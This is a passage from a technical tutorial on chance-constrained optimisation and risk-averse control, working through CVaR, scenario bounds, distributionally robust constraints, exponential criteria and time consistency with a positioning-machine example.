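The weighted-sum constraint gives a convex set when ε is at most 50%, meaning that any blend of two acceptable portfolios is also acceptable. This holds because the standard deviation of a blend is never more than the same blend of the two standard deviations. Above 50%, z is negative, so a larger standard deviation helps to meet the constraint, and a blend of two acceptable portfolios can be unacceptable. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006) proved that a similar convex form exists for a wider family of distributions, called radial.

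The positioning machine also has a convex set of acceptable speeds, because its spread is constant and its mean error is a bowl-shaped function of cycle time. If the spread s(x) varied with speed, it could rise between two acceptable speeds and make one between them unacceptable.

Noise that takes discrete values can make a problem nonconvex even when everything else is linear. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, give an example in which a plan must cover two random requirements together with probability at least 60%. The requirements have nine possible pairs of values. Supplying 0.75 of the first item and 1.25 of the second succeeds with probability 66%, and supplying 0.5 and 1.5 succeeds with probability 70%. The plan halfway between them, 0.625 and 1.375, succeeds with probability 46%, because it falls short whenever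 the first requirement is 0.75 or the second is 1.5.

Miller and Wagner found that the shape of a joint constraint depends on which of its terms are random. If only the limits are random, the joint probability is usually not concave (dome-shaped), as solvers need, but its logarithm is concave for an important class of distributions. With independent normal limits, for example, the logarithm is a sum of log Φ terms, each of which is concave. If the coefficients that multiply the decision are random and normal, the constraint is not concave.

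Even when the acceptable set is convex, the solver must be able to calculate the probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, call the combination of convexity and a probability that can be calculated efficiently a "rare commodity". Their example is a weighted sum whose random coefficients are uniformly distributed over a box. The acceptable set is convex for any ε below 50%, but no efficient algorithm can calculate the probability to high accuracy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

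### Dividing the risk among several limits

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. A decision-maker with a joint constraint can therefore give each limit its own share of the risk, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and enforce each limit separately. If the shares add up to ε, the joint constraint holds.

Splitting a total risk of 5% equally among ten limits gives each one 0.5%, which raises the factor for normal noise from 1.645 to 2.576. The split is more conservative when violations tend to occur together. If they are independent, the true probability of breaking at least one limit is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%, so the inequality adds almost no extra caution. If all ten limits break on the same moves, that probability is only 0.5%, a tenth of the accepted 5%.

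Dividing the risk unequally, called risk allocation, can recover some of the lost performance. Suppose a part passes ten points, each with its own limit, and the operator sets the speed at each point. The error has a standard deviation of 1.2 µm at two sharp corners and 0.1 µm at eight points on straight stretches. Starting from equal shares, moving 0.1 percentage points of risk from a straight point to a corner reduces the margin needed at the corner by 0.076 µm and increases it at the straight point by 0.008 µm. Moving more risk helps until the reduction no longer exceeds the increase.

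| | Risk at each corner | Margin at each corner | Risk at each straight point | Margin at each straight point | Sum of the ten margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.5% | 3.09 µm | 0.5% | 0.26 µm | 8.24 µm |
| Unequal shares | 2% | 2.46 µm | 0.125% | 0.30 µm | 7.35 µm |

The unequal shares in the table are close to the best possible. They cut the margin at the corners by a fifth and the total by 11%. If each micrometre of margin adds 0.1 s, as it does between the medium and slow settings, the machine saves about 0.09 s a move.

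Finding the best shares is easy here because the spread at each point is fixed and z(1 − ε) is a convex function of ε below 50%. When the spread also depends on the settings, the problem contains products of the two unknowns, and Küçükyavuz and Jiang say that optimising the shares is difficult in general. They say that people commonly use equal shares, which is conservative. Kogan and Lejeune call the solutions from Boole's inequality "very conservative", which is fair for limits that tend to be violated together.

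But a decision-maker who does not know how the violations are related cannot safely assume a tighter bound than Boole's inequality gives, since the violations may never coincide. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report a result by Xie and colleagues that, for some problems in which each limit has its own separate source of uncertainty, the inequality gives the exact worst case.

### The CVaR approximation

A chance constraint in effect scores each run 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 if it does not, and requires the average score to be at most ε. The jump from 0 to 1 causes the trouble with convexity. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex curve that never lies below it. The average score on this curve is at least as large as the probability of violation, so any setting that keeps this average at or below ε also satisfies the chance constraint.

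Many curves would do. The lowest of them, apart from a choice of scale, is a ramp:

score = max(1 + (Z − L)/t, 0)

The score is zero for outcomes at least t below the limit, 1 at the limit, and more than 1 beyond it. The solver chooses the width t that makes the test easiest to pass. Writing s for L − t, the requirement that the average score be at most ε becomes

s + (1/ε) × average of max(Z − s, 0) ≤ L

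The left-hand side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so minimising over s gives the CVaR, the average cost in the worst fraction ε of cases. Requiring this average to be within the limit is the tightest approximation that Nemirovski and Shapiro's construction can produce. The approximation is convex whenever Z is a convex function of the settings for every value of the noise.

CVaR is conservative because its ramp penalises near misses and counts large violations more than once. On the positioning machine, it requires a margin of 2.48 µm and a cycle of about 1.05 s. The best ramp is then 0.50 µm wide, so a move that strays by 9.75 µm scores 0.5 and one that strays by 10.5 µm scores 2. The average score is 5%, but the machine breaks the limit on only 2.0% of moves, which is less than half of the permitted risk.

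Rare, large errors widen the gap. If a fault sends 1% of moves 60 µm off the path, they alone contribute 0.2 × 60 = 12 µm to the average of the worst 5%. No speed can then satisfy the CVaR constraint, even though the fault causes only one fifth of the violations that the chance constraint allows.

Calculating CVaR can itself be hard when the outcome is the sum of many independent disturbances. For that case Nemirovski and Shapiro propose the Bernstein approximation, which uses the exponential curve e^((Z − L)/t) in place of the ramp. The average of an exponential of a sum is the product of the separate averages, so the solver can handle each disturbance on its own. For a normal outcome, the best choice of t gives

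m(x) + √(2 ln(1/ε)) × s(x) ≤ L

and the factor at 5% is 2.45, compared with 2.06 for CVaR and 1.645 for the exact constraint. There is no reason to use it on the positioning machine, whose distribution the operator already has, but the approximation is useful when hundreds of unlike disturbances add up.

### Requiring every recorded run to pass

The scenario approach replaces the distribution with a sample. The decision-maker collects N independent runs, called scenarios, and finds the best setting that would have stayed within the limit in all of them. Calafiore and Campi developed it for control engineers in *The scenario approach to robust control design* (2006) and in earlier papers.

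A case with one adjustable number, the speed, shows why the method works. Suppose the operator records how far the peak error deviates from its mean on N moves, and that these deviations do not depend on the speed. The operator then picks the fastest speed at which the mean plus the largest recorded deviation is within 10 µm. More than 5% of future moves at this speed will exceed the limit only if none of the recorded deviations was among the largest 5% of possible deviations. The probability of that is 0.95ᴺ, which falls below one in a million at N = 270.

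With d adjustable numbers and a convex problem, at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and removing any other one leaves it unchanged. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the solution's violation probability exceeds ε with a probability of at most

the sum, from i = 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

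where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. This is the probability that fewer than d of the N scenarios fall in a region that has probability ε. The decision-maker picks a confidence parameter β, the acceptable chance of drawing a misleading sample, and takes N large enough to bring the sum down to β. For a class of problems that always need exactly d scenarios to determine the solution, the formula is exact, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

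A simpler sufficient condition is the one that textbooks often quote:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

*The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) derives it from the exact result. Earlier bounds were looser. *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) improved on a first version in which N grew in proportion to 1/β. The table applies all four to a problem with two adjustable numbers, using a 5% risk level and a β of one in a million.

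| Source | Condition on N | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| First version, cited by Calafiore and Campi | d/(εβ) | 40,000,000 |
| Calafiore and Campi, improved version | (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε) ln(2/ε) | 852 |
| Campi and colleagues | (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 633 |
| Campi and Garatti | the exact sum | 326 |

Because β appears inside a logarithm, raising the confidence by making β ten thousand times smaller only increases the number of scenarios from 633 to 1,002. Adding decision variables increases the number faster. Nemirovski and Shapiro criticised the method because an earlier bound required 285,063 scenarios for 200 variables, a 1% risk level and a β of 1%. The 2009 formula reduces that to about 40,900, which is still too many for most physical experiments.

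Requiring every scenario to pass also makes the solution cautious. Averaged over many samples, a solution with two variables and 326 scenarios breaks the limit on at most 0.6% of runs, although the decision-maker would have accepted 5%. In the operator's one-variable problem, the largest of 270 deviations is typically about 2.8 standard deviations, or 3.4 µm, which exceeds even the slow setting's margin of 3.0 µm.

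With a larger sample of 2,000 recorded moves, the operator can discard the 56 with the largest deviations and still have less than one chance in a million that the chosen speed breaks the limit on more than 5% of moves. This reduces the required margin to about 1.9 standard deviations, or 2.3 µm. With more decision variables, the guarantee depends on how the decision-maker chooses which scenarios to remove. *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2023) examines this dependence.

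All these guarantees assume that the scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution as future runs. If the machine shifts from day to day, 270 moves made on a single day do not meet that condition. The scenarios must also be the outcomes themselves, not noisy measurements of them. If the operator uses single gauge readings, the largest of 270 deviations is typically about 4.3 µm, and the guarantee covers the next reading rather than the next peak error.

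In control problems the random quantity is often the system itself. Campi and colleagues designed a device that cancels a measured disturbance in a system with four uncertain parameters. They drew 5,206 combinations of parameters and minimised the largest output variance among them. With a β of 10⁻¹⁰, the variance was at most 1.16 for all but 1% of the possible systems. They note that the probabilities may only describe how much importance the designer gives to each case. If the parameters are fixed but unknown, the 1% is epistemic. It is a share of the candidate systems, and if the real system is in that share, its output variance will always exceed 1.16.

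If the problem is not convex, the number of scenarios that determine the solution has no limit known in advance. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) therefore count these scenarios after finding the solution and base the guarantee on that count. Paulson and Mesbah (2020), in *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees*, apply this to controllers by simulating each of a short list of promising settings on the same scenarios. When two of 326 scenarios determine the solution, the formula they use gives an upper bound of 9.0% on the violation probability, compared with 5% from the convex result.

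### Knowing only the mean and the variance

A distributionally robust chance constraint must hold for every distribution in a chosen collection, called the ambiguity set. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), many people regard Scarf's 1958 paper on how many newspapers a vendor should stock as the first work in this field.

The classic ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean m and standard deviation s. To find the worst probability that the outcome exceeds the mean by k standard deviations, take any u ≥ 0. If Z − m is at least ks, then (Z − m + u)² is at least (ks + u)², so

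P(Z − m ≥ ks) ≤ average of (Z − m + u)² / (ks + u)² = (s² + u²) / (ks + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = s/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). This is Cantelli's inequality. Setting it equal to ε and solving for k gives the constraint

m(x) + √((1 − ε)/ε) × s(x) ≤ L

At a 5% risk level, the factor is √19 ≈ 4.36, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. The positioning machine would need a margin of 5.23 µm, far more than any of its speeds allows.

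The bound is tight because some distribution reaches it. On the medium setting, a machine with a mean of 8.0 µm and a standard deviation of 1.2 µm could stray by 7.28 µm on 74% of moves and by just over 10 µm on the other 26%. The mean and variance alone cannot distinguish this machine from one with normally distributed deviations, which breaks the limit on 4.8% of moves.

In the worst-case distribution behind the 4.36 factor, the worst 5% of outcomes all have the same value, so their average equals the threshold and VaR and CVaR coincide. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that, for a single constraint with known mean and covariance, the robust chance constraint and the robust CVaR constraint are equivalent, so using CVaR to protect against large violations does not make the constraint stricter here.

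Few real machines produce only two values, and *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) notes that critics have called such distributions pathological. Assuming only that the distribution has a single peak reduces Cantelli's bound to 4/9 of its value at small risk levels, which lowers the factor at 5% from 4.36 to 2.81. If the distribution is also symmetric, a bound that goes back to Gauss in 1821 gives 2.11. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) uses this sequence of assumptions to plan electricity generation.

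*Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) assumes that the distribution has a single peak at a known point, and uses the wider bound if that assumption fails. The extra assumption can also make the problem harder to solve. *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018) gives an exact form for distributions with a single peak at a given point, but this form has infinitely many constraints, one for each value of an auxiliary parameter.

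The mean and variance are estimates. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) allows the true mean to lie anywhere in a region around the estimate, whose size adds to the factor. If the operator allows for an error of 0.30 µm in the mean (two standard errors from 100 readings), this adds 0.25 standard deviations and raises the factor to 4.61. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, build the ambiguity set from historical data, so the set can shrink as data accumulate.

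Another option is a set of distributions whose density is close to an estimated one. This can be less conservative than using only the mean and variance, because the density also describes the distribution's shape. A related option is the Wasserstein set, which contains every distribution within a given distance of the recorded sample. Küçükyavuz and Jiang say that moment-based sets are more conservative than these when plenty of data is available, but that a Wasserstein constraint is generally harder to solve.

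### What each method needs and what it costs

The table applies each method to the positioning machine at a 5% risk level, with a true standard deviation of 1.2 µm.

| Method | What the operator must know | Margin in standard deviations | Margin | Moves per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal equivalent | the noise is normal; mean and variance | 1.645 | 1.97 µm | 3,605 |
| Scenarios, worst 56 of 2,000 discarded | 2,000 independent outcomes | about 1.9 | about 2.3 µm | about 3,500 |
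| CVaR | the distribution (here normal) | 2.06 | 2.48 µm | 3,437 |
| Robust, symmetric with one peak | that shape; mean and variance | 2.11 | 2.53 µm | 3,419 |
| Bernstein | the average of an exponential of the noise (here normal) | 2.45 | 2.94 µm | 3,291 |
| Robust, one peak | that shape; mean and variance | 2.81 | 3.37 µm | no tested speed passes |
| Scenarios, all 270 must pass | 270 independent outcomes | about 2.8 | about 3.4 µm | usually no tested speed passes |
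| Robust, any shape | mean and variance | 4.36 | 5.23 µm | no tested speed passes |

The normal equivalent loses the least output, but its guarantee holds only if the variation is normally distributed. If it isn't, the 4.8% violation rate on medium could be as high as 26%. Assuming instead that the distribution is symmetric with one peak reduces output by about 5% and removes much of that risk.

The 4.36 factor is rarely the right choice for a machine that runs thousands of times a day. Anyone who has estimated the variance well has enough outcomes to draw a histogram, which would show that the machine has more than two possible errors. The factor makes more sense when the mean and variance come from a data sheet or someone else's summary and the underlying outcomes are unavailable.

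The methods differ far more when the risk level is small. At 0.1%, the normal factor is 3.09 and the factor for a distribution of unknown shape is 31.6. The scenario approach with one adjustable number and a β of one in a million needs 13,809 runs. The positioning machine makes that many moves in about four hours, but a process that runs once a day would take 38 years.

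## Risk-averse control over time

A chance constraint on the positioning machine fixes one speed in advance. Many decision-makers instead act repeatedly and can respond to what has happened since their last decision. A reservoir operator, for example, sets the gates each day after checking the water level. Risk aversion is harder to apply here because a plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow.

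### Policies, cumulative costs and dynamic programming

The state is whatever the decision-maker needs to know about the present situation, such as the water level. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. The cumulative cost is the sum of the costs over all steps, and it is random because disturbances affect each step.

Suppose a part on the positioning machine sits x µm from its target. The operator applies a correction of u µm, a random disturbance of w µm follows, and the part ends up x + u + w from the target. The disturbance is normal with mean zero and variance σ² = 1.44 µm², the machine's process variance. Each step has a cost of u² + (x + u + w)², because large corrections wear the machine and large offsets spoil the part.

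Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The average cost of that step is u² + (x + u)² + 1.44, which is lowest at u = −x/2, so a risk-neutral operator corrects half the offset. The average cost is then x²/2 + 1.44. One step earlier, the operator adds that figure to the cost of the current step and minimises u² + 1.5(x + u)² plus a constant, which means correcting 60% of the offset. As the number of remaining steps grows, the share settles at about 62%. The variance of the disturbance affects only the constant, so the corrections would be the same on a machine with twice the noise.

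The backward calculation works because costs already incurred add the same amount to the average of every option, so the operator can ignore them. Most risk measures do not have this property.

### An exponential cost

The exponential criterion does have it. It is the entropic measure applied to the whole cumulative cost C:

(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(θC))

where θ is the coefficient written as γ for a single decision. An exponential of a sum is a product, so past costs multiply the average for every option by the same factor and leave the ranking of options unchanged. As Wang and Chapman set out, the backward calculation is almost the same as before, except that the operator takes the exponential average of the next step's cost instead of the plain average.

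According to *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021), Howard and Matheson first studied the criterion in 1972 for systems with finitely many states. Jacobson applied it in 1973 to linear systems with quadratic costs, like the example above. Whittle and colleagues extended it in the 1980s and 1990s to systems whose state the controller cannot fully observe.

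For small θ the criterion is close to a mean-variance measure. Write m for the mean of C and v for its variance. To second order, e^(θC) is 1 + θC + θ²C²/2, and its average is 1 + θm + θ²(m² + v)/2. The logarithm of 1 + y is about y − y²/2, so the terms in m² cancel and leave θm + θ²v/2. Dividing by θ gives

m + (θ/2) × v

The terms left out bring in every higher moment of the cost, as *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) notes.

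With normal disturbances, the criterion for the last correction works out as

u² + (x + u)²/(1 − 2θσ²) + a constant

The operator now gives the remaining offset more weight and corrects a share 1/(2 − 2θσ²) of it. With θ = 0.2 that is 70%, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral operator. The correction now depends on the noise variance, so an operator who mistakenly used the variance of the readings, 2.25, would correct 91%.

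Jacobson's solution applies the same change at every step. The ordinary method uses a backward recursion, called a Riccati equation, to calculate P, the eventual cost per squared micrometre of offset. In the risk-averse version, the operator replaces P with P/(1 − 2θσ²P) before choosing each correction. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Xu, Gao and He, 2024) gives the matrix form for systems with several state variables.

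### When the criterion becomes infinite

The denominator 1 − 2θσ² reaches zero at θ = 1/(2σ²). In the simplest case, where the cost is w², the weight on each outcome rises as e^(θw²), while the normal density of w falls in proportion to e^(−w²/2σ²). If θ is below 1/(2σ²), the density falls faster than the weight rises, and the criterion equals −ln(1 − 2θσ²)/(2θ). If θ is at or above 1/(2σ²), the average of e^(θw²) is infinite.

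For the machine's variance of 1.44 the threshold is 0.347 per µm². For the variance of the readings it is 0.222.

| θ | Criterion, true variance 1.44 | Mean plus θ/2 times variance | Criterion, variance of readings 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.99 |
| 0.2 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 5.76 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 2.06 | infinite |
| 0.35 | infinite | 2.17 | infinite |

The breakdown does not appear in the mean-variance approximation. An operator who counts gauge error as process noise would conclude that θ = 0.3 is unusable, although the true criterion is finite there.

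The field calls this "neurotic breakdown" (Moehle, 2021, *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*). Beyond the threshold every policy has an infinite cost, so the criterion cannot rank them. It becomes unreliable before θ reaches the threshold. At θ = 0.3 the weights have the same effect as raising the standard deviation of the disturbance from 1.2 to 3.25 µm, so the result depends mostly on deviations that the operator has hardly ever seen. A real machine's deviations are bounded, so its true criterion would be finite, but the value would depend on the shape of a tail that nobody has measured.

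The threshold also falls as the series of steps gets longer, because a disturbance affects all the later steps. In the correction example it is 0.347 for one step, 0.203 for two and 0.174 for a long series. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the threshold for problems of this kind. Feedback raises the threshold. If the operator had to fix both of two corrections in advance, it would be 0.133 instead of 0.203.

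### The link to worst-case control

Whittle showed that the exponential controller for a linear-quadratic system is also the solution of a game. Moehle describes the opponent as "nature", which picks a disturbance by trading pessimism against plausibility. In the correction example, the opponent chooses w to maximise

(x + u + w)² − w²/(2θσ²)

The second term penalizes the opponent for choosing an implausible disturbance. At θ = 0.2, the opponent's best choice is 1.36 times the offset that remains after the correction, and the operator who plans against it again corrects 70%. The breakdown occurs once θ exceeds 1/(2σ²), because the penalty is then too small to stop the opponent from choosing ever larger disturbances.

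H-infinity control limits the largest possible ratio of the total cost to the sum of the squared disturbances, without using probabilities. Smith and Chapman report that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the exponential controller for an endless series is identical to the "minimum entropy" H-infinity controller. Choosing θ therefore also sets a worst-case guarantee. If the part starts on target and θ is 0.1, the total cost in the example is at most 1/(2θσ²) = 3.47 times the sum of the squared disturbances, whatever their distribution. As θ rises towards 0.174, the guaranteed ratio falls towards 2, the lowest that any controller can achieve. At that limit, the operator corrects the whole offset at every step.

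This guarantee is a good reason to use the exponential criterion when the noise may not be normal, but the criterion is a weaker way to control spread. In simulations that Wang and Chapman cite from their group's earlier work, stronger risk aversion did not always reduce the variance of the cost. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* that the risk-aversion coefficient has no direct meaning in terms of variance and that the calculated values can grow exponentially with it.

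Penalising the variance directly is harder because the variance of a total has no simple backward recursion unless the state carries extra information. Learning algorithms usually estimate the variance with a second model. Panda and colleagues instead penalise the spread of the algorithm's own running estimates, and cut variability by 74% in a case study of superconductor manufacturing. They require this spread to stay bounded but not to match the variance of real outcomes, so the penalty can mix process noise with uncertainty about the estimates.

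### A plan abandoned halfway

A workshop machines castings, 10% of which turn out to be hard. A normal casting costs $10 to machine. The operator can rework a hard casting first, at a total cost of $50, or machine it at once, which costs $30 nine times out of ten and $150 when the tool breaks. The operator wants to minimize CVaR with a 10% tail.

| | Rework hard castings | Machine them at once |
|---|---|---|
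| Average cost over all castings | $14.00 | $13.20 |
| 10% CVaR before the casting arrives | $50 | $42 |
| 10% CVaR with a hard casting on the bench | $50 | $150 |

Before a casting arrives, the worst 10% of cases are the hard castings, so the operator compares the average cost of the two treatments for them and plans to machine them immediately. When a hard casting arrives, the worst 10% of the remaining cases are the broken tools. The operator now compares $150 with $50 and reworks the casting.

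The plan already covered hard castings, so nothing unexpected has happened. Yet an operator who always switches has a higher average cost, and a higher CVaR judged from the start, than one who follows the plan. The 10% CVaR is not time consistent, because the plan it ranks best today is no longer best when the later step arrives. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the general pattern, in which a decision-maker rates one cost as riskier than another in every possible state tomorrow but less risky today.

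*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives a decision tree of the same kind, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) gives a numerical example in which an investor abandons a hedge. The mean and the exponential criterion never cause this reversal, because both rank the remaining options the same way at the start and at the later step.

*Beyond CVaR* (2025) distinguishes the consistency of a policy from the consistency of the preferences behind it. Consistent preferences guarantee a consistent policy only when there is a single best policy. If two policies tie for best, the decision-maker may still switch between them.

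### Limits on a total probability

A limit on the total probability of failure can cause the same reversal. Suppose the workshop is warm on half of all mornings and cold on the other half. Running an order fast saves 20 minutes on a warm morning and 5 on a cold one, with a 10% chance of exceeding the error limit on either. Running it slowly never exceeds the error limit. The evening before, the operator looks for the quickest plan with at most a 5% chance of exceeding the error limit, which is to run fast only on warm mornings.

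If the morning is warm, running fast has a 10% chance of violation. An operator who applies the 5% rule again at that point must run slowly and loses the 20 minutes.

*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) traces the problem to an incomplete state. An operator who knows only the weather does not know how much of the total risk the plan assigned to this branch. Including that information in the state restores consistency, but in the paper's general treatment the state must then be a whole probability distribution.

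Tracking one extra number is sometimes enough to keep a plan consistent over time. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) treats a dam that must meet a requirement with a probability of about 90%, and adds to the water level a second state variable that carries the requirement forward. In simulations, the resulting policy met the requirement 89.6% of the time. Restarting at step 3 with the carried number still at 90% gave 90.2%. In the workshop, the number to carry is the remaining allowance, which is 10% on warm mornings and zero on cold ones.

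### Three remedies and their prices

One remedy is to nest the risk measure so that it is consistent over time. The decision-maker calculates the risk of the last step, adds it to the cost of the step before, calculates the risk of that sum, and so on back to the start. Ruszczyński developed this approach for dynamic programming in 2010. It needs no extra state, because each calculation uses only the cost of its own step and the result from the step after it.

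For the castings, the nested 10% CVaR of machining at once is $150, both on the bench and at the start, so the operator plans to rework hard castings and does so. But the $150 is the average of the worst 1% of cases, not the worst 10%, and each further level of nesting can narrow the tail further. The sum of 100 independent normal costs, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a 5% CVaR 20.6 above its mean. The nested 5% CVaR adds 2.06 at every step, which puts it 206 above the mean. Wang and Chapman note that a nested measure is hard to relate to a safety requirement because its result is a risk of a risk.

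Another remedy, which Bäuerle and Ott worked out in 2011, keeps the ordinary CVaR and adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over a threshold s of s plus 1/α times the average excess of the total cost over s. For a fixed s, minimising the average excess is an ordinary risk-neutral problem, provided that the state includes the accumulated cost. The decision-maker solves this problem for each threshold and then picks the threshold that gives the formula its lowest value.

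With a threshold of $30, the cost of a hard casting exceeds the threshold by $12 on average if the operator machines it at once and by $20 if the operator reworks it. Machining is better, and the formula gives 30 + 10 × (0.1 × 12) = $42. With a threshold of $50, reworking is better, but the formula gives $50, so the operator keeps the $30 threshold. When a hard casting arrives, the operator compares average excesses over $30 instead of calculating a new CVaR, and so still machines the casting at once, as planned.

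CVaR takes more computing time because the running cost is one more continuous quantity to track. Wang and Chapman report the earlier comparison on a simulated stormwater system with 48 time steps. On 30 processor cores, the exponential criterion took 10 minutes and CVaR took 136 hours, although the code was not optimized for speed. For a thermostat with a single state, the times were 2 and 25 minutes on four cores.

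The simplest remedy is to commit to the original plan. Smith and Chapman point out that the policy from an enlarged state is itself called a pre-commitment policy, so the running cost helps calculate the plan, but the operator still has to follow it. A supervisor who sees only a hard casting and a 10% chance of a $150 loss may overrule it. The plan also depends on what counts as the start, so applying a 10% CVaR to each casting can lead to a different plan than applying it to a day's total cost.

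*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) compares nested and committed CVaR with a fixed version that uses the same tail at every stage. Only the fixed version gives inconsistent choices. For a single safety target over a known period, the committed version seems best because its parameter keeps its plain meaning. Nesting makes more sense when nobody can bind later decision-makers, or when the enlarged problem is too big to solve.

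### A CVaR recursion that is not optimal

Because tracking the running cost takes a lot of computation, many researchers used a different extra state, the current tail fraction, which lies between 0 and 1. Each new state the decision-maker reaches receives a share of the original tail. For example, if the casting turns out to be hard, that state takes up the whole 10% tail, so its tail fraction is 100% and only its average cost matters. For a fixed policy, the CVaR at the start is the least favourable weighted average of the next states' CVaRs, over all ways to divide the tail among those states. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed optimising policies in the same way, by choosing the best action separately for every state and tail fraction.

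Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the computer divides the tail fractions. Their counterexample has one decision and uses rewards, so higher is better. The decision-maker starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1 the choice is between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. The aim is to maximize the average reward over the worst half of cases.

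| Share of the worst half that comes from state 1 | Gamble | Sure reward | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value | −14 | 0 | 4 |

A decision-maker has to choose one action in state 1, and that action's true CVaR is the lowest value in its column. The sure reward is best, with a CVaR of 0. The recursion instead allows a different action for every division of the tail, so it takes the lowest value in the last column, which is 4. No policy achieves a CVaR of 4. At the division that produces this value, the gamble looks as good as the sure reward, although its true CVaR is −14.

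The error affects several published algorithms and work on motion planning for automated vehicles. It does not affect using CVaR to evaluate a fixed policy, or the methods that track the running cost. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar recursion finds the best policy for VaR. For a related measure, entropic value at risk, a published recursion fails even when the policy is fixed.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when the failure occurs. The recursion never underestimates a policy's CVaR, and is exact only if one division of the tail is consistent with all of the policy's actions. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting tail fraction, although many researchers had hoped to train one policy on all tail fractions and choose the fraction later. They recommend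 training a separate policy for each intended risk level.

### A price on breaking the limit

Dynamic programming can also handle a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that any step of a run breaks the limit. This probability depends on the whole run, but the backward calculation needs costs that add up step by step. Ono, Kuwata and Balaram's *Joint chance-constrained dynamic programming* (2012) therefore replaces the probability with the average number of steps that break the limit. The algorithm adds a penalty λ to the cost of each such step and solves the resulting ordinary problem, then adjusts λ until the risk is acceptable. The paper applies this method to a simulated Mars landing with four million states at each time step.

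For the workshop's morning orders, λ is a penalty in minutes per violation. Running fast adds 0.1λ minutes to the objective, so it is worthwhile on warm mornings if λ is below 200 and on cold mornings if λ is below 50. At λ = 25 the operator always runs fast, and the total risk of 10% is too high. At λ = 100 the operator runs fast only on warm mornings, and the risk is 5%. Repeatedly halving the interval between these values leads to 50, the lowest λ that meets the 5% limit.

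The limit may fall between the risks of the available single policies. If the operator accepted only 3%, the price would rise to 200, at which running fast and running slowly on warm mornings cost the same. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) prove in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a random mixture of at most two policies is then optimal. Here the operator would draw lots before the order, with a 60% chance of running fast on warm mornings and a 40% chance of running slowly, for a total risk of 0.6 × 5% = 3%.

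A sum of indicators counts a run with three violations three times, so limiting its average is safe but, as with Boole's inequality, can be too strict. Schmid and colleagues make the calculation exact by adding a state that is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterward. The penalty then applies once, at the end of the run.

The exact solution can behave in ways a safety engineer would dislike. After one violation, further violations add no penalty, so the policy ignores the limit for the rest of the run. If every safe action performs poorly enough, the policy may choose an action that is likely to break the limit, and use up the permitted risk there. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial". Counting every violation gives up some performance but still discourages violations after the first, and is the better choice when repeated violations add to the damage.

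Long runs need a different risk level from single moves. The medium setting breaks the limit on 4.8% of moves, so the chance of 100 moves without a violation is only 0.7%. Under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) handles endless runs by adding three state variables, one of which equals 1 only at the first violation, so that the chance of ever breaking the limit can be written as a sum over steps.

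Computation is the main obstacle for all these methods, since every trial value of the risk penalty requires a full backward calculation. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) finds the right penalty with a single linear programme, but the programme's other outputs can lead to poor actions, so finding the policy takes a further calculation. *Vulcan* (2018) handles much larger problems by randomly sampling possible futures, but its policies are slightly worse.

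## Chance constraints in feedback control

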